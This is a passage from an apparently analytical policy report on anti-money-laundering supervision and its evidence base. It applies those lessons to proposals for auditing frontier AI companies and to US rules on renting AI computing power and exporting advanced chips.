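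Opponents point out that law firms will now have two regulators, one for money laundering and one for professional conduct. A Treasury minister told the Lords that costs should not rise materially but knew of no calculation of what having two regulators would cost. The Law Society of Scotland also warns of a gap in protection for clients. The FCA could bar a law firm from property work while the firm was still holding a homebuyer's money. The Society can currently step in to complete the purchase, but it believes that neither regulator could do so under the bill, according to Scottish Legal News' *Law Society*. Parliament could close this gap by amending the bill.

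Public supervision may not solve the underlying problem either. *Unfinished Business*, from the think tank RUSI, notes that in FATF's current round of evaluations, no country has yet earned the top rating for supervising businesses outside finance, such as law firms, and only Singapore has earned the second-highest. The United States does not supervise lawyers or accountants for money laundering.

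Britain's experience is good evidence against dividing the work among 22 bodies and against asking an organization to both represent and police its members. It is weaker evidence about a body like FINRA, which is the only one in its field, can impose large fines and leaves lobbying to separate trade associations.

### An auditor of auditors for AI

In AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors examine the companies that build the most capable systems. The auditors would see confidential material, such as records of how a company trained a model and made safety decisions, and would publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. They could also examine systems a company uses only internally.

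The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but the paper considers this level not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), not FINRA. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

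The PCAOB and FINRA are private nonprofits funded by industry, and the SEC must approve their rules. But FINRA examines brokers directly, while the PCAOB examines auditors. The SEC also appoints the PCAOB's board, which gives the government more control than it has over FINRA's. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, whose audits it oversees. An AI overseer funded this way would still depend on AI companies' money, though no company could legally withhold its share. The auditors might also depend on those companies for their fees, so the paper calls for other ways to pay them and for rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

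In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed something closer to self-regulation. The government would set the results it wants and license several private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one of them. Competition might encourage better methods of checking, but companies could choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to be willing to revoke a regulator's license.

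Both proposals depend on an overseer that acts when a private checker does poor work, and OPBAS took about seven years to act for the first time. Funding would also be harder than it is for FINRA, which has thousands of members and can lose a dispute with one without endangering its budget. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. If five of them split an industry body's costs equally, each would supply a fifth of the budget, and the body would need a legal right, like the PCAOB's, to collect from a company that disliked its findings.

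## Does paper compliance crowd out detection?

Bankers have complained for years that examiners make them write too much and catch too little. Three years after Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for the largest US banks, told lawmakers that examinations had produced a "check-the-box, documentation-focused regime," according to Williams, in *Banks Criticize Slow Pace of AML Act Implementation*. The critics' argument has four premises:

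1. Examiners reward documentation.
2. Banks therefore move effort toward documentation.
3. The extra paperwork does not improve detection.
4. So banks catch less crime than they could catch for the same money.

Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, a bank might produce more paperwork to please examiners but hire extra clerks to write it, without taking time from its investigators.

### What examiners reward

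The bank lobbyist Greg Baer told senators in January 2018 that examiners grade large banks on policies, procedures and things they can count, such as alerts and reports (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). He said examiners "do not know of or consider" cases where a bank helps the police catch someone.

Baer spoke for the banks, but the examiners' manual largely supports him, since it tells them to focus on a bank's policies and processes. Reviewers usually judge even a suspicious activity report by the quality of its text. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* notes that they look for clear writing and a full account of who did what, neither of which shows whether the report helped anyone.

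Examiners have little choice, given the information available to them. In 2022 GAO found that law enforcement agencies "largely do not collect" data on how the reports affect their cases, according to ABA Banking Journal. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks or examiners which reports were useful.

Still, good files do not fully protect a bank, because examiners also read real accounts. The examiner at Tern River would have criticized the bank for missing the phone shop no matter how neat its paperwork was.

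### What banks spend the money on

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 11 banks and credit unions each spent between about $14,000 and about $21 million on BSA compliance in 2018. Compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest and about 0.6 percent at the three largest. GAO warned that 11 institutions cannot represent the whole industry.

| Work | Average share of direct compliance costs |
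|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | 29% |
| Reporting, mostly of suspicious activity | 28% |
| Internal controls, independent testing and training | 18% |
| Software and outside firms | 17% |
| Other duties, such as records of funds transfers | 9% |

The third row, which includes the written policies, the audit and the training courses, accounted for less than a fifth of the spending. Examiners always check these items, so one might expect the row to be the largest if banks worked mainly to satisfy examiners.

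Suspicious activity reporting shows a similar pattern. About 83 percent of its cost went to monitoring and investigating alerts, and only about 7 percent to completing and filing reports. But some of that 83 percent is also paperwork. If an analyst looks at an alert for 10 minutes and then spends 20 minutes writing up why it is harmless, GAO's figures count all 30 minutes as investigation. GAO did not separate investigation from documentation, so its data do not show how much documentation costs.

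The banks' own estimates have a similar problem. The Bank Policy Institute later surveyed its members and found that they spend 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Much of the gap may depend on whether the count includes time spent on alerts that led to no report.

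One credit union in GAO's sample did choose paperwork over judgment. It had between $101 million and $200 million in assets but filed 17,691 currency transaction reports in a year, more than any other institution in the sample except the two largest banks. Many of these reports concerned customers that ran money services businesses. The credit union could have sought exemptions for them, but it kept filing because each report cost it about $3, while each exemption would have required a yearly review.

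That is a clear case of a firm producing reports because doing so is easier than deciding which ones matter. But the exemption rule was the cause, and the credit union might have done the same if no examiner had visited. To show that examiners push banks toward paperwork, a researcher would need to compare how banks spend their time before and after an examination, and no such comparison appears to exist.

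### Sixteen million alerts and a 4 percent follow-up rate

The numbers that critics quote most often come from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which its member banks fund. Nineteen of those banks supplied the data, so the industry that wanted lighter rules also produced the evidence. According to the institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, these banks employed more than 14,000 people on BSA compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports and more than 5.2 million currency transaction reports.

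Some of the banks also recorded whether the police followed up with questions. At those banks, a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports and an average of 0.44 percent of currency transaction reports led to a follow-up.

Follow-ups are a poor measure of how many suspicious activity reports the police use, so the 96 percent without one were not necessarily useless. The police can search FinCEN's database and read a report without telling the bank. A detective who learns from a report where a suspect banks may then send an ordinary subpoena, which the bank has no reason to connect with its report. The subpoena may also come years later, after the survey has closed. GAO adds that even prosecutors may not know that a report started their case, because investigators keep the reports confidential.

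The 4 percent is therefore a minimum. The true share is higher, but the survey cannot show how much higher.

### How the police use the reports

GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used BSA reports to do so. At least 74 percent of these users said they either had no other source for the information or had only a less efficient one. Without a report, an investigator might need informants or surveillance to find out which banks a suspect uses, and then a subpoena for each one. One agency told GAO that this can take weeks or months.

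FinCEN reported in December 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 percent of all suspicious activity reports. That is 15 times the banks' follow-up rate, though the reports reviewed were not necessarily useful.

IRS criminal investigators publish the most detailed figures. According to *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), they checked 94 percent of their cases against BSA data in fiscal year 2025. In 88.6 percent of the investigations they opened, the main suspect appeared in at least one BSA report. But only 11.7 percent of investigations began with such a report.

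By the IRS's own count, the first signal came from something other than BSA data in almost nine out of ten cases. Yet in the press release on these figures (IRS, 2026), Guy Ficco, who heads the agency's investigators, called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right." The 88.6 percent may also overstate how useful the reports are. Two-thirds of the suspects had a currency transaction report, which a bank must file on an honest car dealer as well as on a tax cheat. Such a report may help an investigator find cash, or it may only confirm that the suspect runs a business.

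FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which has the newest totals, reports that firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Government users ran more than 63.9 million searches. The FBI arrested 5,957 people linked to BSA reports. It could also link the reports to 47.6 percent of the active investigations in its organized crime and drug program and 15.1 percent of those in international terrorism.

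FinCEN also surveyed users of its data, and 91 percent of respondents found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But only about 1,400 people responded, and FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the value of the results. People who find the data useless are probably less likely to respond, so the 91 percent figure may be too high.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, divided the FBI's 5,957 arrests by 28.7 million reports and got a "success rate" of 0.02 percent. This figure understates the reports' usefulness because it counts only one agency's arrests and because most of the 28.7 million are routine currency transaction reports. Cato makes a stronger point when it separates cases that began with a report from those in which police consulted reports later. The government usually justifies the reports by arguing that crime would otherwise go unnoticed,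 but the IRS figures suggest that they more often help with crime that someone has already noticed.

### The reports nobody opens

Currency transaction reports are the best example of paperwork that is of little use. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the roughly 167 million reports that firms filed from fiscal year 2014 through 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have reached about $72,880 in 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in each of those ten years.

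Reports can go unopened for reasons outside the bank's control. In 2018, less than 1 percent of local police forces and prosecutors had direct access to the database, and GAO found that many did not know what it could offer them. An unopened report can still produce a lead, because the FBI runs software over every report.

Abolishing these reports would also free less money than one might expect from their number. The 11 banks in GAO's 2020 study spent about $7 on each report, and all the reports together made up only about 3 percent of the banks' compliance costs. The law requires the reports, so lighter examinations would not reduce their number.

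### 80 launderers and 10,000 false alarms

Even a good control produces many false alarms when the people it looks for are rare. The millions of harmless alerts are therefore not in themselves evidence of failure, though critics often treat them that way.

Take a bank with 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are launderers. Its control flags 80 percent of the launderers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

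| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 100 | 80 |
| Honest customers | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,079 |

Only one flagged customer in 126 is a launderer, although the control classifies about 99 percent of customers correctly. Catching all 100 launderers would barely help, raising the share to only one in 101. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the control wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest customers instead of 1 percent, about one flagged customer in 14 would be a launderer.

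Even if no examiner ever visited this bank and its owner sincerely wanted to catch launderers, somebody would still have to look at 10,079 customers. At two hours each, this would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for 11 full-time analysts. Any search for rare offenders among many customers has this problem, including a search of a cloud company's customers.

If an examiner also wants a written reason for every closed alert, and each reason takes half an hour, the bank needs another 5,000 hours. Documentation then takes up about a fifth of the analysts' time. The critics have a case only against these added hours, not the original 20,000.

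Some of the 5,000 hours may even help, because if the same customer triggers another alert a year later, the next analyst can see what the last one checked. The rest are wasted if nobody reads the notes.

Examiners can also add false alarms by making banks afraid to reduce the sensitivity of their software. Suppose the bank flags 2 percent of honest customers as a precaution and catches 85 launderers instead of 80. That adds about 10,000 false alarms, or 2,000 for each additional launderer caught. A bank might reasonably choose a less sensitive setting, but it would then have to explain the change to an examiner.

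The arithmetic fits what real banks report. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. We can't tell from that ratio alone whether the bank was wasting time on paperwork or looking for something rare.

### Crying wolf

Examiners and prosecutors might do more harm through fines than through paperwork. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) presents the first formal model of this danger. The title refers to the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him.

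In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but never for reporting an honest customer.

The bank will therefore file a report whenever the expected fine is larger than the cost of filing:

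*chance of laundering × chance the government finds out × fine > cost of a report*

Suppose a report costs $1,000 and the government uncovers 5 percent of the laundering that banks do not report. For a suspicious transaction with a 2 percent chance of being laundering, any fine above $1 million is enough to make the bank report it. For an ordinary one with a chance of 1 in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. Between those two amounts, the bank reports what looks suspicious and leaves the rest alone, which is what the government wants. (The fine must also be large enough to make the bank pay for monitoring in the first place.)

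In Takáts's model, a bank reports every transaction once the fine exceeds $200 million. The government then learns no more from the bank's reports than it would if the bank reported nothing. As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they would be without any fines. Society ends up worse off than it would be without fines, because it also has to pay for the monitoring and reporting.

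Takáts proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage them from filing weak ones. He also suggested that regulators temporarily exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines. He concluded that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and a bank that misses something will already be more likely to get caught.

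His evidence came from the United States. Suspicious activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose steeply. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

This fits the model but does not prove it. Prosecutors may have brought fewer laundering cases for other reasons, such as agents being moved to terrorism cases after 2001. The largest US fines also punish the collapse of a whole program, as at TD Bank, rather than a single missed transaction. Takáts acknowledged that regulators describe their fines this way, but argued that they judge a program by what it missed.

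The model may also be out of date. In the model, useless reports hide useful ones, which was truer when people had to read every report. Software can now search millions of reports for one name, so a weak report does less harm than it did in 2006, though it still takes up the bank's time and exposes an honest customer's affairs to the government.

A fee could lead a bank to look less carefully, because it would save money by having fewer suspicions to pay for. Takáts relied on fines to prevent this, so a regulator would have to set both the fee and the fines well, but it does not know most of the numbers in the formula.

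### What inspections did to Italian banks

The most direct test of how inspections affect banks' reporting of suspicious transactions comes from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential records on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013 to compare inspected banks with similar uninspected ones, before and after the inspections.

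Inspected banks filed about 18 percent more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports and rates each one, gave high ratings to about as many of the additional reports as it gave low ones, and the share of high-rated reports did not change significantly. Inspections thus produced more useful reports, whereas the critics' and Takáts's arguments imply that most of the extra reports should have been worthless.

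Gara and colleagues also found that banks filed more reports when the authorities followed up an inspection with anything from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. An inspection alone had no clear effect. A lack of follow-up may also explain why so many American money transmitters ignored the IRS's letters.

One result does fit the critics' suspicions. Banks also rate their own reports, and the share they labeled high-risk rose by about seven percentage points after an inspection. The intelligence unit's ratings showed no such improvement. The banks may have believed they were finding more serious cases, or wanted to look as if they were.

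The study has limits. The authorities did not choose which banks to inspect at random, and the four authors worked for the central bank and the intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections. A highly rated report also does not necessarily lead to a conviction. Italian penalties may have been too mild to make banks cry wolf, and heavier American fines could still do so. Gara and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on persuasion, but only more numerous in the United States.

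### Do the rules stop less than 0.1 percent of criminal money?

The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that AML rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances worldwide, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals.

Pol's estimate is the money recovered divided by the money criminals make. Nobody knows how much criminals make, and a single bank's detection rate has the same problem of an unknown total. A commonly cited United Nations estimate puts global laundering at $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. If governments recovered $3 billion, that would be 0.38 percent of the lower figure and 0.15 percent of the higher one.

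Recovered money is also a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out prison sentences and the crimes people don't commit because they couldn't use the proceeds. If a bank reports a $10 million scheme and prosecutors decline the case, the measure doesn't include the bank's work. But police recover some money without help from banks, so the estimate could also overstate what the rules achieve.

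The share depends heavily on which money one counts, and it is very different when victims report the theft and the total is known. FinCEN runs a program that helps victims of online fraud get their money back. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds, and foreign partners froze about half of it. This is little evidence of how well routine monitoring works, because the victims had already reported the thefts.

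Even if Pol's figure is right, it doesn't support the claim about paperwork. The figure would be just as low whether banks kept perfect files and caught nobody or caught many launderers whom the police then ignored.

Researchers can avoid guessing the total by studying a single rule change. The economists Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams did this for controls that Colombia introduced in 2008. Bank deposits then fell in areas with heavy drug trafficking, which suggests that the controls kept some drug money out of the banks, though it may only have moved elsewhere. Banks that had relied on those deposits cut their lending in other parts of the country, and legitimate small firms that borrowed from them suffered.

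### Closing accounts to avoid the trouble

Other honest customers lose their accounts. Banks sometimes close or refuse accounts for a whole group of customers, such as check cashers or firms that send money abroad, instead of judging them one by one. This practice is called **de-risking**.

A bank can have sound business reasons to restrict higher-risk accounts. Suppose a check casher brings in $3,000 a year, and the bank spends 40 hours a year reviewing the account at $100 an hour. The account loses $1,000 a year even if the owner is honest, before counting the risk of a fine. The banks in GAO's 2020 study limited access to some higher-risk products and services, and generally did not try to recover such costs from customers.

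GAO estimated from a 2018 survey that about 80 percent of banks near the border with Mexico limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew closer scrutiny from regulators. This links supervision to account closures more directly than any evidence links supervision to paperwork.

Most customers classed as high-risk have probably done nothing wrong. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey put about 2.36 million customers in that category, and at the median bank only about 6 percent of high-risk customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report.

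Closing accounts can also make detection worse. A money transmitter that loses its bank may move to a less careful one or use more cash, and the police then see less of its business. Yet a bank that drops its riskiest customers will look safer to an examiner and have fewer alerts to document. Some closures do stop criminals, and TD Bank should have turned away the people who brought it bags of cash.

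### Which premises hold

Examiners do reward documentation. Their manual, their orders and the lack of feedback from the police all encourage them to do so, and FinCEN's proposed program rule would not change that much.

Banks respond to examiners, but the evidence does not show that they respond mainly with paperwork. In Italy, banks filed more reports, and about as many of the extra reports were good as bad. There is better evidence that banks close accounts, which does more serious harm than excess paperwork because it affects customers who never chose to deal with an examiner.

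The claim that extra paperwork does not improve detection is true of most currency transaction reports, which are numerous but cost little. The claim is unproven for suspicious activity reports because investigators use them often, but mostly in cases that began some other way.

Nobody has shown that banks could catch more crime for the same money. Showing this would require giving some banks relief from documentation and then comparing what they and other banks detect, using seeded tests or replayed cases. The time analysts spent on paperwork also didn't cause the worst known failures, at TD Bank and HSBC. TD Bank left most of its transaction volume unmonitored, and HSBC let unreviewed alerts pile up.

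## What compute rules require, and how much of it could be examined

Banks must run an anti-money-laundering program, and examiners visit to check it. At the end of 2026, US law does not appear to require cloud companies that rent out computing power for AI to run a similar program or be examined. It does forbid some companies to serve certain customers without permission, but compliance with that ban is much harder to examine than a program.

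### A program or a permission

A **program duty** requires a firm to keep a system running, such as a procedure for identifying customers. A bank's duty to run an AML program is one example. An examiner can visit in any year and judge the system, whether or not a criminal has used it. A **licensing duty** prohibits a firm from doing a particular thing, such as selling to a certain customer, without government permission. A firm that never does it has complied, even if it has no system and avoided a violation only by luck.

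Two invented cloud companies show how a program duty differs from a licensing duty. Pike Compute asks new customers only for a credit card, but happens to have no customers from a restricted country. Heron Compute checks who owns every customer, but a restricted company gets through with forged documents. Pike has breached a program duty, and Heron probably hasn't. Under a licensing duty, Pike has done nothing wrong, but Heron has served a forbidden customer. Heron has a defense if the law punishes only those who knew.

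Agencies mostly enforce licensing duties after a breach. The disk-drive maker Seagate shipped more than seven million drives to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and 2021 without the required licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, fined Seagate $300 million in April 2023. It also ordered several years of audits, which resemble bank supervision but began only after the shipments.

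Banks have both kinds of duty. Economic sanctions forbid them to deal with listed people without a license, but no general rule requires them to keep a sanctions program. Examiners review banks' sanctions screening anyway, because they are already there with a legal right to see the records. A licensing duty can therefore be examined if someone has a reason to visit, but no examiner regularly visits cloud companies.

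### The program Commerce proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a program duty for US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the legal term for renting out computing power and storage. Each provider would have needed a written program for identifying its foreign customers. The proposal gave Commerce four ways to supervise these programs:

- **Yearly certification.** The provider would certify that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also certify that it had recorded each failure to verify a customer and what it did about it.
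- **Compliance assessments.** Commerce could inspect a provider's program whenever it judged the risk high enough, and recommend corrections.
- **Audits.** Commerce could ask for an audit of the program after an assessment.
- **Orders to limit accounts.** Commerce could forbid providers to open or keep accounts for particular foreigners or for customers in particular countries, or set conditions on those accounts.

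This would have given examiners plenty to review, but it would have set no schedule for reviewing it. Unlike the bank agencies, which examine every bank, Commerce would have chosen which providers to assess. A provider that looked low-risk could have certified its own program for ten years without a visit. Pike might look low-risk because it asks its customers nothing and so has few failed checks to record.

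The proposal rested on two executive orders. The first, which President Trump signed in January 2021, supports the customer identification program and the account limits. The second, President Biden's AI order of October 2023, supported a duty to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duty. Commerce could still adopt the rest of the proposal under the 2021 order, but it appears not to have issued a final rule as of early December 2026.

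### What the November 2026 rule forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since created a licensing duty instead. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a company to get a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center abroad if it has "knowledge" that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to a company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

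BIS decides on applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

The rule closes a gap that BIS had left open for years. In January 2009, and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. BIS confirmed that requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). A Chinese company that could not get chips for its own building in Singapore could therefore rent them in someone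 else's. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is suspected of having sold remote access to Chinese firms.

The rule still controls the movement of chips rather than their rental. A data center abroad that already has its chips must get a license if it later begins to supply a restricted company above the threshold, even if it took no part in the original export. But a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so the rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data center in Texas. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer.

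A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

### The threshold in chips

The data-center control applies above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's published speeds for two of its chips, without a shortcut that skips zeros, give these results:

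| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 |

The H100 figure is for the version used in large servers. These usually hold eight chips each, so the threshold is about 95 servers. Renting them for a year would cost about $13 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. A provider may have only a few dozen customers of that size and could investigate each one, whereas the bank with 10,000 false alarms had to screen a million customers.

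TPP measures speed, not total use. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold and one that rents 7,000 for a week far exceeds it, yet the first gets five times as much computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. With 758 chips, the same work would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. The threshold would slow a company trying to match today's best models, but one willing to wait could still train what was a strong model two years ago.

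Customers can also split their orders among providers. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If one operator links 500 H100s in Malaysia to 500 in Thailand and rents them to a Chinese company, the total is 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold. But if the company rents 300 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, each provider supplies 4.7 million TPP and has no obvious reason to ask for a license. No single provider can see all the orders, whereas a money transmitter can see transactions across its network of agents.

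It is also unclear when a provider must combine the computing power rented by different customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms rent 400 H100s each. Separately they are below the threshold, but together they reach 12.7 million TPP. BIS describes access for "an entity," while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies." The firm says the threshold and how to calculate the total are key issues for public comments.

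### What counts as knowing

Under the export rules, a company counts as knowing a fact if it is sure the fact is true or aware of a high probability that it is. Officials can infer that awareness if the company consciously disregarded what it had learned or deliberately avoided finding out. If a provider sees a new Singapore company order 800 H100s and a Chinese firm pay the bill, it can't claim ignorance by leaving the owner's name off the form.

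Still, a provider that asks more questions faces more legal risk if it makes a bad decision, because it knows more. Suppose Heron asks a customer about ownership and records a vague answer, while Pike never asks its customer. If both customers turn out to have Chinese parent companies, Heron's own file may be the best evidence against it. To use Pike's failure to ask as evidence, the government must show that Pike was avoiding the answer and not merely careless. Under a duty to run a compliance program, that failure would itself be the violation.

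BIS has tried to reduce this advantage. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks on direct and indirect ownership. This is part of complying with the license requirement rather than a separate duty to run a program, so weak checks would probably matter mainly as evidence that the provider should have known. Pike may be risking a violation, but it is hard to say what BIS would penalize until a restricted customer rents enough chips.

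### The deadline and the comments

Data centers that were already supplying restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." Under its ordinary procedures, BIS can take up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, so a data center that spends December preparing its application may not get an answer in time.

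BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, without asking for comments first. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies, and that BIS relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so providers will probably have to comply with the current wording even if BIS later changes it.

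The deadline also puts existing providers in an awkward position, because an application shows BIS whom the data center has been serving and on what scale. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier services of this kind were legal. A provider that relied on the 2009 advice may reasonably hesitate to describe its past business to an agency that now takes a different view.

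### The government's case and the industry's

The government's main reason for the rule is that renting a chip gives a company the same computing power as owning one. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments. It credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule lists the uses the government fears, including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

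This is a good argument against the old gap, but it does not show that every large Chinese customer is dangerous. A Chinese drug company that rents 800 H100s to study proteins needs the same license as a weapons laboratory. BIS can tell them apart case by case only if someone can find out what the customer really does with the chips.

Sellers worry about lost business and legal risk. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). Even before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, which drew a complaint that this would "definitely hurt business," according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A revenue test is easy to check, but a provider could pass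 it and still break the law. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm, earn about a tenth of its revenue from China and still be well above the 51 percent threshold.

Nvidia has also argued for years that export controls push Chinese companies to build their own chips. If so, a rule on remote access could drive customers away from American suppliers without holding those customers back for long. The argument is weaker while Chinese chips remain scarce, because a company that cannot rent Nvidia's chips may have no good substitute. It also doesn't address who should screen customers, or how well.

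### Screening as a condition of a chip license

A license can create something to examine, because the government can attach conditions to it. BIS did this on January 15, 2026, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse to let exporters send certain chips to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. To have an application considered case by case, the exporter must meet several conditions that concern the buyer's own customers:

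- It must obtain a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures and give it to BIS. The procedures must keep military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.
- It must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will pass on AI models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

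BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what applicants certify, by any method it considers appropriate. It expected only about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to read each buyer's procedures closely. But even excellent written procedures, like Alder Bank's, show only how a program is designed.

BIS is stricter about the chips themselves. An independent American laboratory must choose and test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in the deal beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The conditions don't require an outsider to test whether the buyer's customer screening works. A chip's speed is much easier to measure than a customer's honesty, but screening is what keeps prohibited customers from using the chips once they arrive.

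The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also tried approving data centers in advance. Its 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, let trusted data centers in some countries receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Approved data centers had to keep records and accept on-site reviews by US officials, the closest any of these rules came to a bank examination. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended such approvals to chip exports to most countries, with security and reporting conditions, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

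### Bills and foreign rules

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. The bill would extend export control law to foreigners who use controlled technology over a network, so BIS would no longer have to tie its rules to the shipment of a chip. That could settle the argument over the 2009 advice and extend the rules to chips located in the United States. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. Even if it does, it would let BIS require licenses but would not itself make any cloud company keep a screening program.

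Since July 2025, Malaysia, one of the five countries in the November rule, has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips. This too is a licensing duty. It covers shipments, so it does not apply to a Malaysian data center that keeps its chips and rents them to a foreign customer.

### What an examiner could check now

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Kind of duty | What an examiner could check |
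|---|---|---|---|
| IaaS proposal of 2024 | No final rule | Program | Nothing yet; if adopted, the written program, the certifications and a sample of customers |
| Chip license conditions of January 2026 | In force | License with screening conditions | Licensed buyers' procedures and their lists of remote users |
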